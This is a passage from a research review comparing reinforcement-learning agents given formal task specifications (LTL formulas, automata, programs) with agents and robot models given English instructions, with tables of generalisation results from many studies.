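The notation made little difference. When the Transformer received programs instead of English sentences, its success fell by 3.1 points on the ordinary tasks and rose by 2.7 on the harder ones. The LSTM gained 1.8 and 6.4 points. Programs seem to help somewhat with longer tasks, since success dropped less between the ordinary and harder tasks when either design read programs.

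The interpreter made a very large difference. The interpreter agent with the full policy beat the best network that read programs by 37 points on the ordinary tasks and 50 on the harder ones. The agent with the simpler policy, which differs only in how it combines the subtask with its view of the world, still led that network by 32 and 43 points. An agent that read a program with a neural network performed much more like an agent that read English than like one with an interpreter.

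The perception module complicates this comparison because Sun and colleagues trained it separately on correct answers about the world, which reward alone does not provide. To compensate, they gave the end-to-end networks the correct answer to every possible condition at every step, even during testing, while the interpreter had to rely on its module's predictions. More accurate information therefore can't explain the interpreter's lead, although the networks still had to learn which of the many answers mattered at a given moment.

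The interpreter tracks which line comes next, determines which branch applies and reduces a long instruction to a description that fits in ten numbers. The experiment does not separate the effects of these jobs. Sun and colleagues also did not test an agent that first translates the English into a program and then runs the interpreter, and they left that translation to future research. Such a test would have measured how much of the 94% an English-speaking user could get.

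Some of the English instructions were also ambiguous. One annotator wrote "Place an iron on (7,2) and repeat 4 times", followed by a condition for selling gold. In the original program, the repetition applies to placing the iron, which happens five times. Another reader could place one piece of iron and then go through the selling step four times. The original program determined success, so an agent that followed the second reading would have failed. In another published example, the translator wrote "mine iron" where the program mines gold. The scores for English therefore mix the network's failures with the translators', and Sun and colleagues don't report how common such cases were. Since the gap between English and programs is small, ambiguity can't have lowered the language agents' scores very much. Their difficulty in following any long instruction probably hid most of its effect.

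### Facts about blocks as goals

A few months later, *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) put a formal description between the sentence and the policy. The agent controls a simulated robot arm with three blocks. Nine yes-or-no facts describe the scene: whether the blocks in each pair are close together, and whether each block is above each of the others. Only 35 combinations of these facts are physically possible.

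The agent first learned, without any instructions, to produce all 35 arrangements. A separate network then learned to choose a suitable target arrangement from the current arrangement and a sentence such as "get red above green". It trained on 5,000 examples that used 102 different sentences. Many arrangements often satisfy the same sentence, and the network can propose a different one each time.

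For comparison, the researchers trained an agent whose policy took the sentence directly as input. They kept the same learning algorithm and the same network design for handling objects, and gave this agent a perfect reward function.

| Measure | Facts between sentence and policy | Sentence directly to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one instruction, first attempt | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Success on one instruction, up to five attempts | 0.99 | 0.76 |
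| Instructions completed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |

The agent that received sentences directly always succeeded at moving blocks together or apart and always failed to stack them, so further attempts did not help. The other agent could choose a new target after a failure. It could also follow instructions joined with "and", "or" and "not" by combining their sets of target arrangements. On random combinations of instructions, it succeeded 74% of the time at the first attempt and 94% within five. The researchers could not run this test on the first agent because it had no sets of targets to combine.

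The formal description may not explain all of the difference. The agent that learned arrangements also chose what to practise, favouring goals on which it was improving, and it did worse without this curriculum. Akakzia and colleagues do not list the curriculum among the parts that the two agents shared. The sentence agent also appears to have had far less practice. It reportedly trained for 14,000 episodes, while the other agent needed 1,238,000 to reach 95% success at producing arrangements, though one of these figures may be a misprint.

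Another experiment in the same study shows that precision alone is not enough. The researchers replaced the nine facts with exact target coordinates for each block, which are at least as well defined. The policy learned faster with coordinates, reaching 95% success after 708,000 episodes. But when the network that turned sentences into goals received sentences absent from its training, none of the coordinates it proposed satisfied them. With the nine facts, 98% or more of its proposals did. The facts worked because they were about as coarse as the sentences. A sentence like "get red above green" matches a few of the arrangements that the facts can describe, but infinitely many sets of coordinates.

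These tasks describe a final arrangement and not a sequence of events, so nothing in them tests temporal logic or progress tracking.

### Recipes in a text game

In *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) first asked whether a leading language agent was using its instructions at all. They used cooking games in TextWorld, which presents both the surroundings and the possible actions as text. The game tells the player to look in a cookbook, which contains a recipe such as "chop the red potato, fry the red potato, prepare meal". The player earns points for collecting the ingredients, for each step of preparation and for eating the meal, but not for opening the cookbook.

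The agent, GATA, reads the text and maintains a graph of what it infers about the world, such as that the potato is on the counter. Tuli and colleagues trained it once with the normal text and once with the instructions and recipes removed, and its performance hardly changed. In testing, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 games, so it usually played without seeing the recipe. It could still collect points by taking actions that were often useful.

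The researchers then added LTL. A hand-written translator produced the formulas from the game's text, although GPT-3 could do most of this work too. At the start, the formula was X cookbook-is-examined, meaning that the agent has to open the cookbook in the next step. Once it had done so, the recipe became a list of conditions in any order:

F potato-in-player ∧ F potato-is-chopped ∧ F potato-is-fried ∧ F meal-in-player ∧ F meal-is-consumed

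GATA's belief graph served as the labelling function, and a standard program progressed the formula after every step. Once the agent had picked up and chopped the potato, only the last three conditions remained in the formula.

With these additions, the agent did better than GATA at every difficulty level that required preparing food. At the level where the recipe has one ingredient to cut and cook, the new agent's success rate was about 82% of its share of the available points, compared with about 60% for GATA, meaning that it more often finished the tasks it started. Both agents struggled in games with several rooms, where they often failed even to find the kitchen. Tuli and colleagues made the comparison fairer to GATA by correcting two errors they found in its original code, which improved its performance considerably.

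This result does not establish that LTL is easier for an agent to follow than English, because the policy received the formula as text. A small Transformer of the same type as the one that read the game's descriptions read strings such as "eventually player_has_pepper and eventually pepper_is_cut". In one variant, the researchers removed the underscores, leaving something close to clumsy English, and performance stayed almost the same. So this agent did not depend on a special encoder or on a notation very far from English.

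When Tuli and colleagues stopped updating the formula to track progress, performance fell below that of the agents without LTL. A fixed formula still lists the pepper after the agent has picked it up and cut it. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the effect of tracking progress, because the agent also received a bonus when progression reduced a formula to "true", and an agent whose recipe formula never gets shorter may never earn that bonus.

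The reward and the rules for ending an episode had also changed. In addition to the game's points, the agent received 1 for completing a formula and −1 for violating it, and a violation ended the episode. Under the first formula, any opening move other than reading the cookbook was a violation. This was stricter than the game's English instruction to check the cookbook, which didn't require the player to do so immediately.

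The appendix reports tests in which the researchers removed one or both of these changes. The agent still did well with either the extra reward or the early ending alone. With neither, it stopped opening the cookbook, so it never received the recipe formula, and its performance fell to GATA's level. The researchers tested this last variant at only one level of difficulty, with 20 training games. In that setting, the formula brought no benefit unless the agent had an incentive to get it.

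GATA, too, may only have lacked an incentive to read the cookbook. To check, Tuli and colleagues forced it to read the cookbook at the first step of every game, and it did not improve. This counts against that explanation, but GATA still had less help than the LTL agent. It received the recipe's text only once, and after that had only the relations in its graph, such as "apple needs cut". The LTL agent received a short, current list of what remained at every step, and a bonus for finishing it. A better control, which the researchers did not include, would have been an English recipe that stayed in view and lost a line whenever the agent completed an instruction.

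### Translating the sentence before the policy acts

Two later studies kept the English instruction but translated it into something tidier before the policy received it.

Pang and colleagues tested their learned task language on a table with five balls. The 80 tasks all had the form "move the red ball to the left of the blue ball", and each came in 18 phrasings, for 1,440 sentences in total. The task language is a code of zeros and ones that pick out objects and state whether certain relations hold between them. The network learned the relations itself from 100,000 ball movements with descriptions. The researchers hid words in each description and trained the network to produce code that helped predict them. A translator then learned to turn sentences into the code. The policy trained with the code had a success rate 13.4% higher than policies that took natural language directly, and it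 also handled new phrasings.

Pang and colleagues designed the code so that every phrasing of a task would have the same form. A minimized automaton does this by construction, but their translator had to learn it and could make mistakes. The learned code also lacks the main advantage of a formula, because no person defined what its symbols mean and no program can use it to check whether the agent succeeded. The result therefore supports giving the policy a compact, uniform input, whether or not that input has formal semantics.

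*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2025) translates natural-language instructions into formulas. The agent has to pick up an object in a small grid world, where objects come in three shapes and six colours. The 162 tasks combine these attributes with "and", "or" and "not", as in "pick up a red object that is not a ball".

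Their agent begins by learning nine value functions, one for each colour and shape. A value function Q(s, g, a) estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s on the way to object g. The function for "red" gives high values to actions that lead to any red object, and the one for "key" does the same for keys. The agent can then combine them with fixed arithmetic:

- red and key: min(Q_red, Q_key)
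- red or key: max(Q_red, Q_key)
- not red: (Q_max + Q_min) − Q_red

Here Q_max is the value function for a task in which every object counts as a success, and Q_min is the value function for a task in which no object does. The minimum in the first line is high only when both values are high. A red ball has a low minimum because it scores badly for "key", and a blue key has a low minimum because it scores badly for "red". Only the red key scores well for both, although the agent never practised "red key" as a task.

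A large language model receives the sentence and writes ten candidate formulas, in which the nine functions have meaningless names such as Symbol_3. The agent tries each candidate 100 times in the world. If one succeeds at least 92% of the time, the system stores that formula with its sentence as an example for later instructions.

This agent reached a success rate of 92%, the same as a policy given the correct formulas, which the researchers used as an upper bound. An ordinary network given the sentence and the image reached 80% after the same number of steps in the environment. Cohen and colleagues included the 19 million steps of preliminary training in their own agent's total, which makes the comparison fairer. But the two agents differed in almost every way, including whether a large language model helped. They also learned all 162 tasks at once, so the figures measure speed of learning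 more than success on new tasks.

The result adds to the findings of Sun and colleagues. Picking up an object requires no memory of earlier steps, so progress tracking can't explain this advantage. If the formal representation contributed, it did so because fixed arithmetic combined the parts, so the policy did not have to learn how "and" and "not" work.

### Automata and sentences with the same tracker

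Of these experiments, the one by Yalcinkaya and colleagues comes closest to directly comparing formal and natural-language embeddings. Its two agents move through the same grid of numbered tokens, learn with the same algorithm for a million steps and receive an updated task after every step. They differ in the vector that describes the task, which comes from an automaton for one agent and from an English sentence for the other.

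To get sentences that matched the automata, the researchers used a four-billion-parameter language model in two roles. In the first, it received an automaton and wrote an instruction. In the second, it received only the instruction and wrote an automaton. If a program found the two automata equivalent, the instruction went into the dataset. Otherwise the model tried again, given all its earlier attempts and their counterexamples.

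For the task "go to token 2 while avoiding 3, then go to 4 while avoiding 5", the model might write "go to token 2, then go to token 4 while avoiding token 5". The automaton built from that sentence would accept a visit to 3, then 2, then 4, which the original task forbids. The model then receives this sequence as a counterexample, which shows that its sentence should mention token 3.

The procedure may never finish, and it worked poorly on larger tasks. It produced 139 tasks that only require the agent to reach tokens, 479 that also forbid some tokens, and 102 made by randomly changing tasks of the first two types. No automaton had more than four states, and most tasks had a single step, such as going to token 1 or 9 while avoiding 2 and 8. People usually recommend temporal logic for much longer tasks.

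Ambiguity is unlikely to explain the language agent's failures, because a fairly small language model could recover the exact task from every sentence in the dataset. It is still unclear whether the embedding kept the information needed to identify the task in a form the policy could use.

Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained policies on either 100 or 400 of the tasks with forbidden tokens. They tested the policies on their training tasks, on the 79 held-out tasks of the same type, and on the two other types. In another condition, the policy received both vectors side by side. The table gives average success rates over five training runs.

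| Training tasks | Embedding | Trained tasks | Unseen, with forbidden tokens | Unseen, reach only | Unseen, randomly changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Automaton | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 100 | Sentence | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 100 | Both | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 400 | Automaton | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 400 | Sentence | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 400 | Both | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

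With 100 training tasks, the two policies did almost equally well on the tasks they had trained on. On new tasks of the same type, the automaton policy lost 7 points and the sentence policy lost 41. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that a formal task input can produce more systematic behaviour. Both agents had the same progress tracker, tasks and reward, so none of these can explain the difference.

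With 400 training tasks, the sentence policy had not learned the tasks it trained on, so its 0.60 on unseen ones reflects slow learning as well as poor generalization. Training still lasted a million steps, so each task got a quarter as much practice. Yet every score on unseen tasks was higher than with 100 training tasks, and the gap between trained and unseen tasks of the same type shrank from 41 points to 12. More varied practice seems to help a language policy generalize. How much it would help with 10 or 100 million steps is unknown.

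The encoders were very unequal, which remains a possible explanation. The sentence encoder was a frozen general-purpose model trained on ordinary text, where two instructions that differ only in one forbidden number would count as nearly the same. But that number can determine whether the policy succeeds or fails. Yalcinkaya and colleagues measured distances between embeddings and found that the automaton vectors separated tasks more sharply than the sentence embeddings did.

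The automaton encoder, by contrast, had learned from automata of this kind to keep different tasks apart. Its training resembled a game with two automata, φ and φ′. The player chooses events one at a time, both automata read them, and the player scores when φ accepts or φ′ rejects. The encoder E learns vectors whose distance predicts the score:

V(φ, φ′) = ‖ E(φ)/‖E(φ)‖ − E(φ′)/‖E(φ′)‖ ‖

The automata for this training came from the same kind of random generator as the randomly changed tasks in the test. The encoder had therefore already been trained on tasks of that type, although the policy had not been trained on those particular tasks.

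So the experiment compares automata processed by a specialized encoder with English processed by a general-purpose model. Two further conditions, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues did not try, would help separate the effect of the notation from that of the encoder. Researchers could train a text encoder with the same game, so that sentences get the same vector exactly when their tasks are equivalent. They could also write each formula as a line of text and pass it to the general-purpose model. If the formulas then did as badly as the sentences, the encoder would be responsible for most of the difference.

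The policy performed as well with both vectors as with the automaton alone. This suggests that a designer can add a sentence without harming performance, at least when the tasks are small. The result doesn't show any benefit from the sentence, since the sentence contained nothing that the automaton lacked.

### Which part each comparison varies

The table lists the four parts that usually change together when formulas replace sentences. A comparison isolates the effect of one part only if the other three stay the same.

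| Comparison | Notation | Encoder | Progress tracking | Training tasks and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: sentences or codes | differs, but no formulas | differs | same | same |
| Sun and colleagues: Transformer with English or programs | differs | same design | same | same |
| Sun and colleagues: programs with a network or an interpreter | same | differs | differs | same |
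| Akakzia and colleagues: facts or sentences | differs | differs | none needed | differs |
| Tuli and colleagues: with or without LTL | differs | same design, one added | differs | differs |
| Tuli and colleagues: LTL with or without progression | same | same | differs | bonus may differ |
| Tuli and colleagues: LTL with or without extra reward and early ending | same | same | same | differs |
| Pang and colleagues: learned code or sentences | differs | differs | same | same tasks, extra data for the code |
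| Cohen and colleagues: Boolean expressions or sentences | differs | differs | none needed | differs |
| Yalcinkaya and colleagues: automata or sentences | differs | differs | same | same |

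## Tests of each kind of agent on its own

Most researchers test an agent with only one interface. Those who train agents on formulas try them on new formulas, and those who train robots on English commands try them on other commands or in altered scenes. These tests are far more common than matched comparisons and include harder settings, such as the control of robot arms. They cover the same four cases: new combinations, longer tasks, new words or objects, and paraphrases. But we can infer little about one group of agents from the other's success rates, because the agents differ in much more than the interface.

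### Early agents that took formulas

In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) built the policy from a separate trained network for each operator and each object, connected in the same arrangement as the parts of the formula. The system could then handle a new formula by rearranging networks it already had, but León and colleagues point out that every new symbol or object needs another network. Kuo and colleagues left the formula unchanged during an episode, so the policy had to remember what it had already done.

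Vaezipoor and colleagues included an agent of this untracked kind when they tested their system, LTL2Action, on tasks larger than any in training. In the ordered tasks, the agent must complete several sequences of letters at once, such as C then A then B, and also D then A. Training used at most four sequences of up to five letters, and the tests used up to twelve sequences or up to fifteen letters per sequence. Avoidance tasks, which also forbid some letters, grew from two sequences in training to three in the tests, or from three steps to six. The table gives average rewards, on a scale from −1 (violated) to 1 (completed).

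| Agent | Avoidance: as in training | Avoidance: longer | Avoidance: more sequences | Ordered: as in training | Ordered: longer | Ordered: more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, tracked formula | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent network, tracked formula | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network, fixed formula | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
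| Next step only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

All four agents were given the same tasks in LTL, so the notation doesn't explain the differences in their scores. When the recurrent network replaced the graph network, the score on longer avoidance tasks fell from 0.98 to 0.42. Without the tracker, it fell further, to slightly below zero, even though that agent had a learned memory to make up for the missing updates.

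A program gave the agent in the last row the letters that would advance the task and those that would break it, but not the formula itself. The agent still scored 0.94 on the longer ordered tasks, though it was slower than the agent with the graph network because it did not plan beyond the next letter. None of the agents handled a third avoidance sequence well after training on one or two.

León and colleagues found that the part of the network that processes the image can determine whether an agent follows new instructions at all. Their agents moved through grid maps, which they saw as images, and were given instructions such as "get iron" or "get something different from iron". In one of the two settings, the instruction was a row of pictures at the top of the image, so an object new to the agent did not need a new symbol.

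To test whether the agents followed these instructions, the researchers built maps with one rewarded object and one penalised object, neither of which had appeared in training. A reliable instruction pointed to the rewarded object and a deceptive one to the penalised object. An agent that follows instructions should score much higher with reliable instructions. The table gives scores for simple "get" instructions, on a scale where random movement scores 1.

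| Vision network | 6 training objects: reliable | 6 training objects: deceptive | 20 training objects: reliable | 20 training objects: deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network from Atari games | 3.89 | 3.92 | 4.14 | 4.16 |
| Standard residual network | 3.72 | 3.42 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| Network fitted to the grid | 3.25 | 0.26 | 5.43 | 0.11 |
| Fitted network with random, untrained filters | 3.95 | 0.74 | 3.95 | 1.10 |

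The Atari network did equally well whether its instructions were true or false, so it was not using them to choose between new objects. The fitted network, which mapped each grid square to exactly one cell of its output, followed the instructions even when its filters were random. Its results varied a lot between runs with six training objects but were stable with 20.

Ordinary scores would not have shown this. After training on six objects, the Atari network scored 2.87 and the fitted network 1.80 on normal maps with new objects. León and colleagues explain that an agent can collect a good reward just by moving efficiently and reaching every object quickly.

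A year later, León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2021), in *In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This*, tried a different remedy. They gave the policy a description of the surroundings computed without knowledge of the task, and passed the goal through a separate, narrow channel. On maps much larger than those in training, the best network of this design did 33% better than the best conventional one in one environment and 22% better in the other. Performance on new instructions fell when the researchers widened the channel or let the task influence the description. Control tests suggested that only two of the four conventional designs correctly followed instructions about new objects, even though training had drawn on at least 200,000 different formal tasks.

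### Formula agents in 2025 and 2026

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents on the same LTL formulas in three kinds of world: a grid of letters, a plane with coloured zones that a simulated robot drives across, and a space where a robot arm has to reach coloured regions without grasping anything. Some formulas came from the agents' training distribution, while others had structures or lengths that training had not covered. One formula requires the agent to avoid b until it reaches c or d, then avoid e until it reaches f, then go to g, and so on through two more letters.

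The table gives success rates on familiar kinds of formula, followed by those on unfamiliar kinds.

| Agent | What the policy receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the whole remaining formula | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | one subgoal at a time, chosen by a search | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | the whole automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
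| DeepLTL | a sequence of subgoals | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | the current subgoal, with what to avoid | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

LTL2Action's near-total failure is surprising because Vaezipoor and colleagues reported 0.98 on longer avoidance tasks. But their larger tests extended patterns the agent had seen in training, whereas Guo and colleagues also changed how alternatives, prohibitions and sequences fit together. The version Guo and colleagues tested was also weaker, failing on at least four in ten formulas of the familiar kind. Still, an agent that reads a fully compositional language can fail almost every task when the parts are arranged in a new way.

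GenZ-LTL, which Guo's group also developed, does best because its policy never has to process a new arrangement. A program works through the automaton and gives the policy one subgoal at a time, such as "reach green and avoid blue", so each input resembles something from training, however unusual the whole formula is. Sun and colleagues' interpreter got its large lead from the same split between program and policy, which puts most of the systematic behaviour in the program.

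This simplicity makes the policy less reliable when an early choice affects a later goal. In the standard letter and zone worlds, visiting one target doesn't remove another, so looking only one step ahead does little harm. Jackermeier and colleagues changed the zone world so that all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. On the three tasks they designed to require foresight, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49%, 65% and 51% of the time. On the other five finite tasks in that world, it succeeded at least 92% of the time.

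The paper's own agent, StructLTL, reached 92% to 94% on the three foresight tasks. It also uses an automaton, but it turns a path through the automaton into a sequence of short conditions and gives the policy the whole sequence, with more weight on the next few steps. If four different combinations of propositions allow a transition, a standard minimisation procedure may reduce them to a single condition such as a ∧ ¬c. The network then builds each condition's vector from the vectors of its propositions.

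This helps with new combinations of propositions. In a simulated warehouse, Jackermeier and colleagues trained agents on conditions that joined at most two propositions with "and", then tested them on conditions with three, in six tasks. StructLTL's success rates ranged from 77% to 97%. DeepLTL, which receives the permitted combinations as an unstructured set, succeeded 70% to 78% of the time on three of the tasks and only 4% to 12% on the other three. Both agents start from the same LTL formulas and use the same kind of automaton, so the difference must come from how each presents the task to its policy. StructLTL also trained on sequences of at most two steps and still had high success rates on sequences of up to twelve, although the rates fell as the sequences got longer.

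Abate and colleagues found a similar advantage for well-chosen features on a simulated robot with zones of eight colours. Their agent completed 98% of tasks that required it to react to events on the way, but only 79% of long chains in which it had to avoid one colour throughout. LTL2Action completed 74% of the first kind and 39% of the second.

Agents still often fail by breaking prohibitions. Guo and colleagues gave agents endless tasks, such as visiting two zones over and over while never touching a third. In the letter grid, DeepLTL broke a prohibition in 21% to 37% of episodes and GCRL-LTL in about half. GenZ-LTL, which treats safety as a hard constraint during training, broke one in at most 5% of episodes in any of the worlds. All three agents received a formula that specified the prohibition exactly, but whether they obeyed it depended on their training.

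The problem is even harder with several robots. Guo and colleagues tested policies trained for one robot in a world with more than one, using a central program to divide the formula among them. On tasks that required the robots to cooperate, GenZ-LTL succeeded 69% of the time, and the other two agents succeeded 44% and 51% of the time. The policies could not communicate, so one robot had no way to wait for another to finish its part.

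### How many words a formula agent knows

These agents have tiny vocabularies, with twelve propositions in Vaezipoor and colleagues' letter grid and four in their zone world. An agent can learn what each of the twelve letters requires by encountering it thousands of times, so a high score on new formulas measures how well the agent handles new arrangements of familiar propositions.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger vocabulary of 889 propositions. Its agent lives in rooms with balls, squares, keys and doors. A proposition can give an object's colour or leave it open, and can also give a door's state, so there are 49 ways to describe an object. This gives 49 propositions about what the agent is in front of, 21 about what it is carrying, since it can't carry doors, and 819 about one of those 21 being next to something else.

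With so many propositions, generating random tasks no longer works well. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues drew tasks and rooms independently, so a task often mentioned an object that wasn't in the room, such as a red door. Only 2.7% of the task-room pairs were solvable, and an agent trained on them learned to solve almost nothing. A grammar can produce unlimited tasks, as supporters of formulas point out, but most of them may be useless for training in a given world.

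The researchers had more success when they chose the training pairs automatically. Their system estimated how far the agent fell short of its best result so far on each pair, kept the pairs with the largest gaps and made small changes to them. Impossible tasks dropped out because the agent never got any reward from them. By the end, nearly all the stored pairs were solvable, and agents trained on them far outperformed the one trained on random pairs.

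Limiting the generator to objects present in the room was a simpler change that worked about as well. With it, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable, and random training reached about 92% on a set of hand-designed problems. So the obstacle was the mismatch between random tasks and random rooms, which the large vocabulary made much more likely. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that random training was enough for earlier agents because every proposition was available in each of their worlds.

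The vocabulary was still closed, because the designers had listed all 889 propositions in advance and supplied a function to detect them. Guo and colleagues describe new propositions as an open problem. León and colleagues avoid the need for new symbols by using pictures in the instructions, but this requires a picture of the object, and a small square image can't express "fragile" or "yesterday's newspaper".

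### Language agents and their surroundings

Research on language agents had also found that training conditions matter. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent*, Hill and colleagues (2020) treated systematic generalization as emerging, to a greater or lesser degree, from an agent's interaction with its surroundings. León and colleagues, who describe this work, list a fixed point of view and varied training data among the conditions known to help.

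Negation seemed to need especially varied training. León and colleagues report that Hill and colleagues' agent could generalize from as few as six instructions of the form "get the ball", but needed about 100 to generalize instructions to get something other than a named object. With 40 of these negated instructions, it did barely better than chance.

León and colleagues gave their formal language the same kind of negation so that they could compare results. Using the same type of network as Hill and colleagues, they found some generalization after training on only 20 objects. They attribute the improvement to using a separate set of validation objects to choose the network's weights before it became too specialised in its training objects. The formal notation is unlikely to have made the difference, since the instructions in both studies amount to little more than "not" and a noun. The apparent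 limit on how agents learn negation was therefore partly due to when training stopped.

### Robot models under small changes

Recent robots that take English commands usually use a vision-language-action model, which is built on a pretrained vision and language model and turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many of these models score above 90% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

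Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, evaluated ten such models, changing one aspect of the tests at a time. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different position, rewrote the instruction, added or moved objects, and altered the lighting, background or image quality. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the models.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
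|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

Several models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% after a change of camera or starting position. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair for a camera tilted by two to ten degrees. But some tests doubled the camera's distance or moved it far around the scene. A person working from the camera image alone might also need a moment to adjust to those changes.

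These failures have little to do with language. A robot that took formulas and used the same camera would have the same trouble finding the soup. But an observer who sees only the final score could easily blame the instruction for a failure of vision or movement.

Rewording the instructions lowered success less, on average, than most other changes did. The new instructions were longer and more conversational, replaced an object's name with a description, or required more reasoning. Success fell by 14 to 50 points across the ten models, with an average drop of about 25.

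### Robust to rewording, or ignoring the words

The rewording test cannot distinguish a model that understands its instructions from one that never uses them, because neither should change its behavior when someone rephrases the instructions. Fei and colleagues therefore added two more tests.

| Test | A model that follows the instruction | A model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction | does the same task | does the same task |
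| Leave the instruction blank | has to guess | does the same task |
| Name another object in the scene | does the new task | does the old task |

On the tasks that vary the object, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. Its success fell significantly only on the long tasks. In a second test, the researchers changed the instruction and the goal together, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was already in the scene. Success dropped almost to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT was among the worst affected.

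A near-zero score could also mean that the robot understood the request but had never learned to grasp the sauce from that position. So Fei and colleagues looked at individual attempts and found that the arm still tended to reach for the original object. This is much better evidence than the score alone that the model was ignoring the instruction.

Instructions clearly influence what these models do, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore language completely. Rewording the instructions lowered the score of even the least affected model by 14 points and OpenVLA's by almost 50, and performance on the long tasks also fell without an instruction. However, an unfamiliar sentence may disturb a model's movements without helping it choose the right object. The evidence from blank and changed instructions is strongest for one model on some of the tasks, so it does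 not establish how common it is for robot models to ignore language.

Fei and colleagues then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes. Its overall success rate on their benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, mostly because its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. It still succeeded only 30.3% of the time when the arm started in a different position. Success with reworded instructions rose from 81.0% to 85.8%, but a model can improve on that test without relying more on the words. Fei and colleagues did not report results for the new model with blank and changed instructions, so it is unknown whether the further training made it follow instructions more closely or only complete tasks more reliably.

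### The two sets of results side by side

The best formula agents look far more systematic than the robot models on all four kinds of novelty. The table shows the evidence, including Sun and colleagues' earlier result for a network that read English.

| What is new | Agents that take formulas | Agents that take English |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of known parts | 94% to 100% for the best agent that Guo and colleagues tested, 0% to 4% for the worst | almost 0% when Fei and colleagues named a different object in a familiar scene |
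| Longer task | high success on up to 12 steps after training on 2, in Jackermeier and colleagues' tests | from 55% to 32% for Sun and colleagues' recurrent network when instructions about doubled in length |
| Word or object | possible with pictures of objects, as León and colleagues found, but an open problem for new symbols | the encoder accepts any word, but whether the policy can act on it is uncertain |
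| Paraphrase | programs simplify many equivalent formulas before the policy receives them | losses of 14 to 50 points in Fei and colleagues' tests |

Apart from the interface, almost every difference between the tests in this table favours the formula agents. In the main tests, a formula agent in the zone world gets the distance and direction of each coloured zone from a range sensor, and a perfect labelling function signals when it has arrived. The robot model has to find a can of soup in a camera image and close a gripper around it. Guo and colleagues left out grasping because they wanted to test temporal logic, not manual skill.

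The two kinds of agent also learn differently. Formula agents practise by trial and error on random tasks, whereas robot models mostly imitate a fixed set of demonstrations that people had to produce.

The word "unseen" means different things in the two columns. For a formula agent, it usually means a new arrangement of symbols that the agent has practised thousands of times, in a world laid out at random for every episode. In the changed-instruction test, the robot has learned to do one task in a scene and must now do a different one there. No formula agent in the table had to overcome such a habit. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to train a formula agent on scenes that each came with a single task, or a robot model on many tasks in every scene.

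### Would the robot ignore a formula too?

One explanation for the ignored instructions is that language is a poor way to control a robot. The sentences might be ambiguous, or the text encoder might represent requests for soup and for tomato sauce too similarly. Yalcinkaya and colleagues found the second weakness in their sentence embeddings.

Ambiguity can't be the explanation here, since nobody would read "tomato sauce" as a request for soup. The encoder is a more plausible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. When Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained their language agent on 100 tasks, it learned nearly all of them. It couldn't tell from the grid which token to visit, so it must have used the sentences.

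The other explanation is that the scene gives the task away. Suppose every scene s in the training data comes with exactly one task, so that the task is a function of the scene, ψ = g(s). For any policy π(a | s, ψ) that reads the task, there is then another policy,

π′(a | s) = π(a | s, g(s)),

that chooses the same actions on all the training data without reading it. The training procedure has no reason to prefer the policy that reads the task. If it is easier to learn what to do from the image, the model will learn that.

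Fei and colleagues' other results fit this explanation well. Several models did about as well when unfamiliar objects were added but much worse when the target object was moved, so they seem to have learned the target's position more than which object to reach for. The instruction also mattered most in the long tasks, where the scene is more likely to leave the next step unclear. The text-game agent that Tuli and colleagues studied ignored its recipes for a similar reason.

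The argument about g(s) applies whether ψ is a sentence, an automaton or an LTL formula. If the robot had trained on the same demonstrations with F soup_in_basket in place of the English, the scene would still have determined the task, and the formula would have been just as unnecessary. In León and colleagues' experiment, an Atari network received formal instructions with exact meanings and scored the same whether they were true or false. The cause there was the vision network, not the training data, but the result shows that a policy can ignore an instruction even when it is formal.

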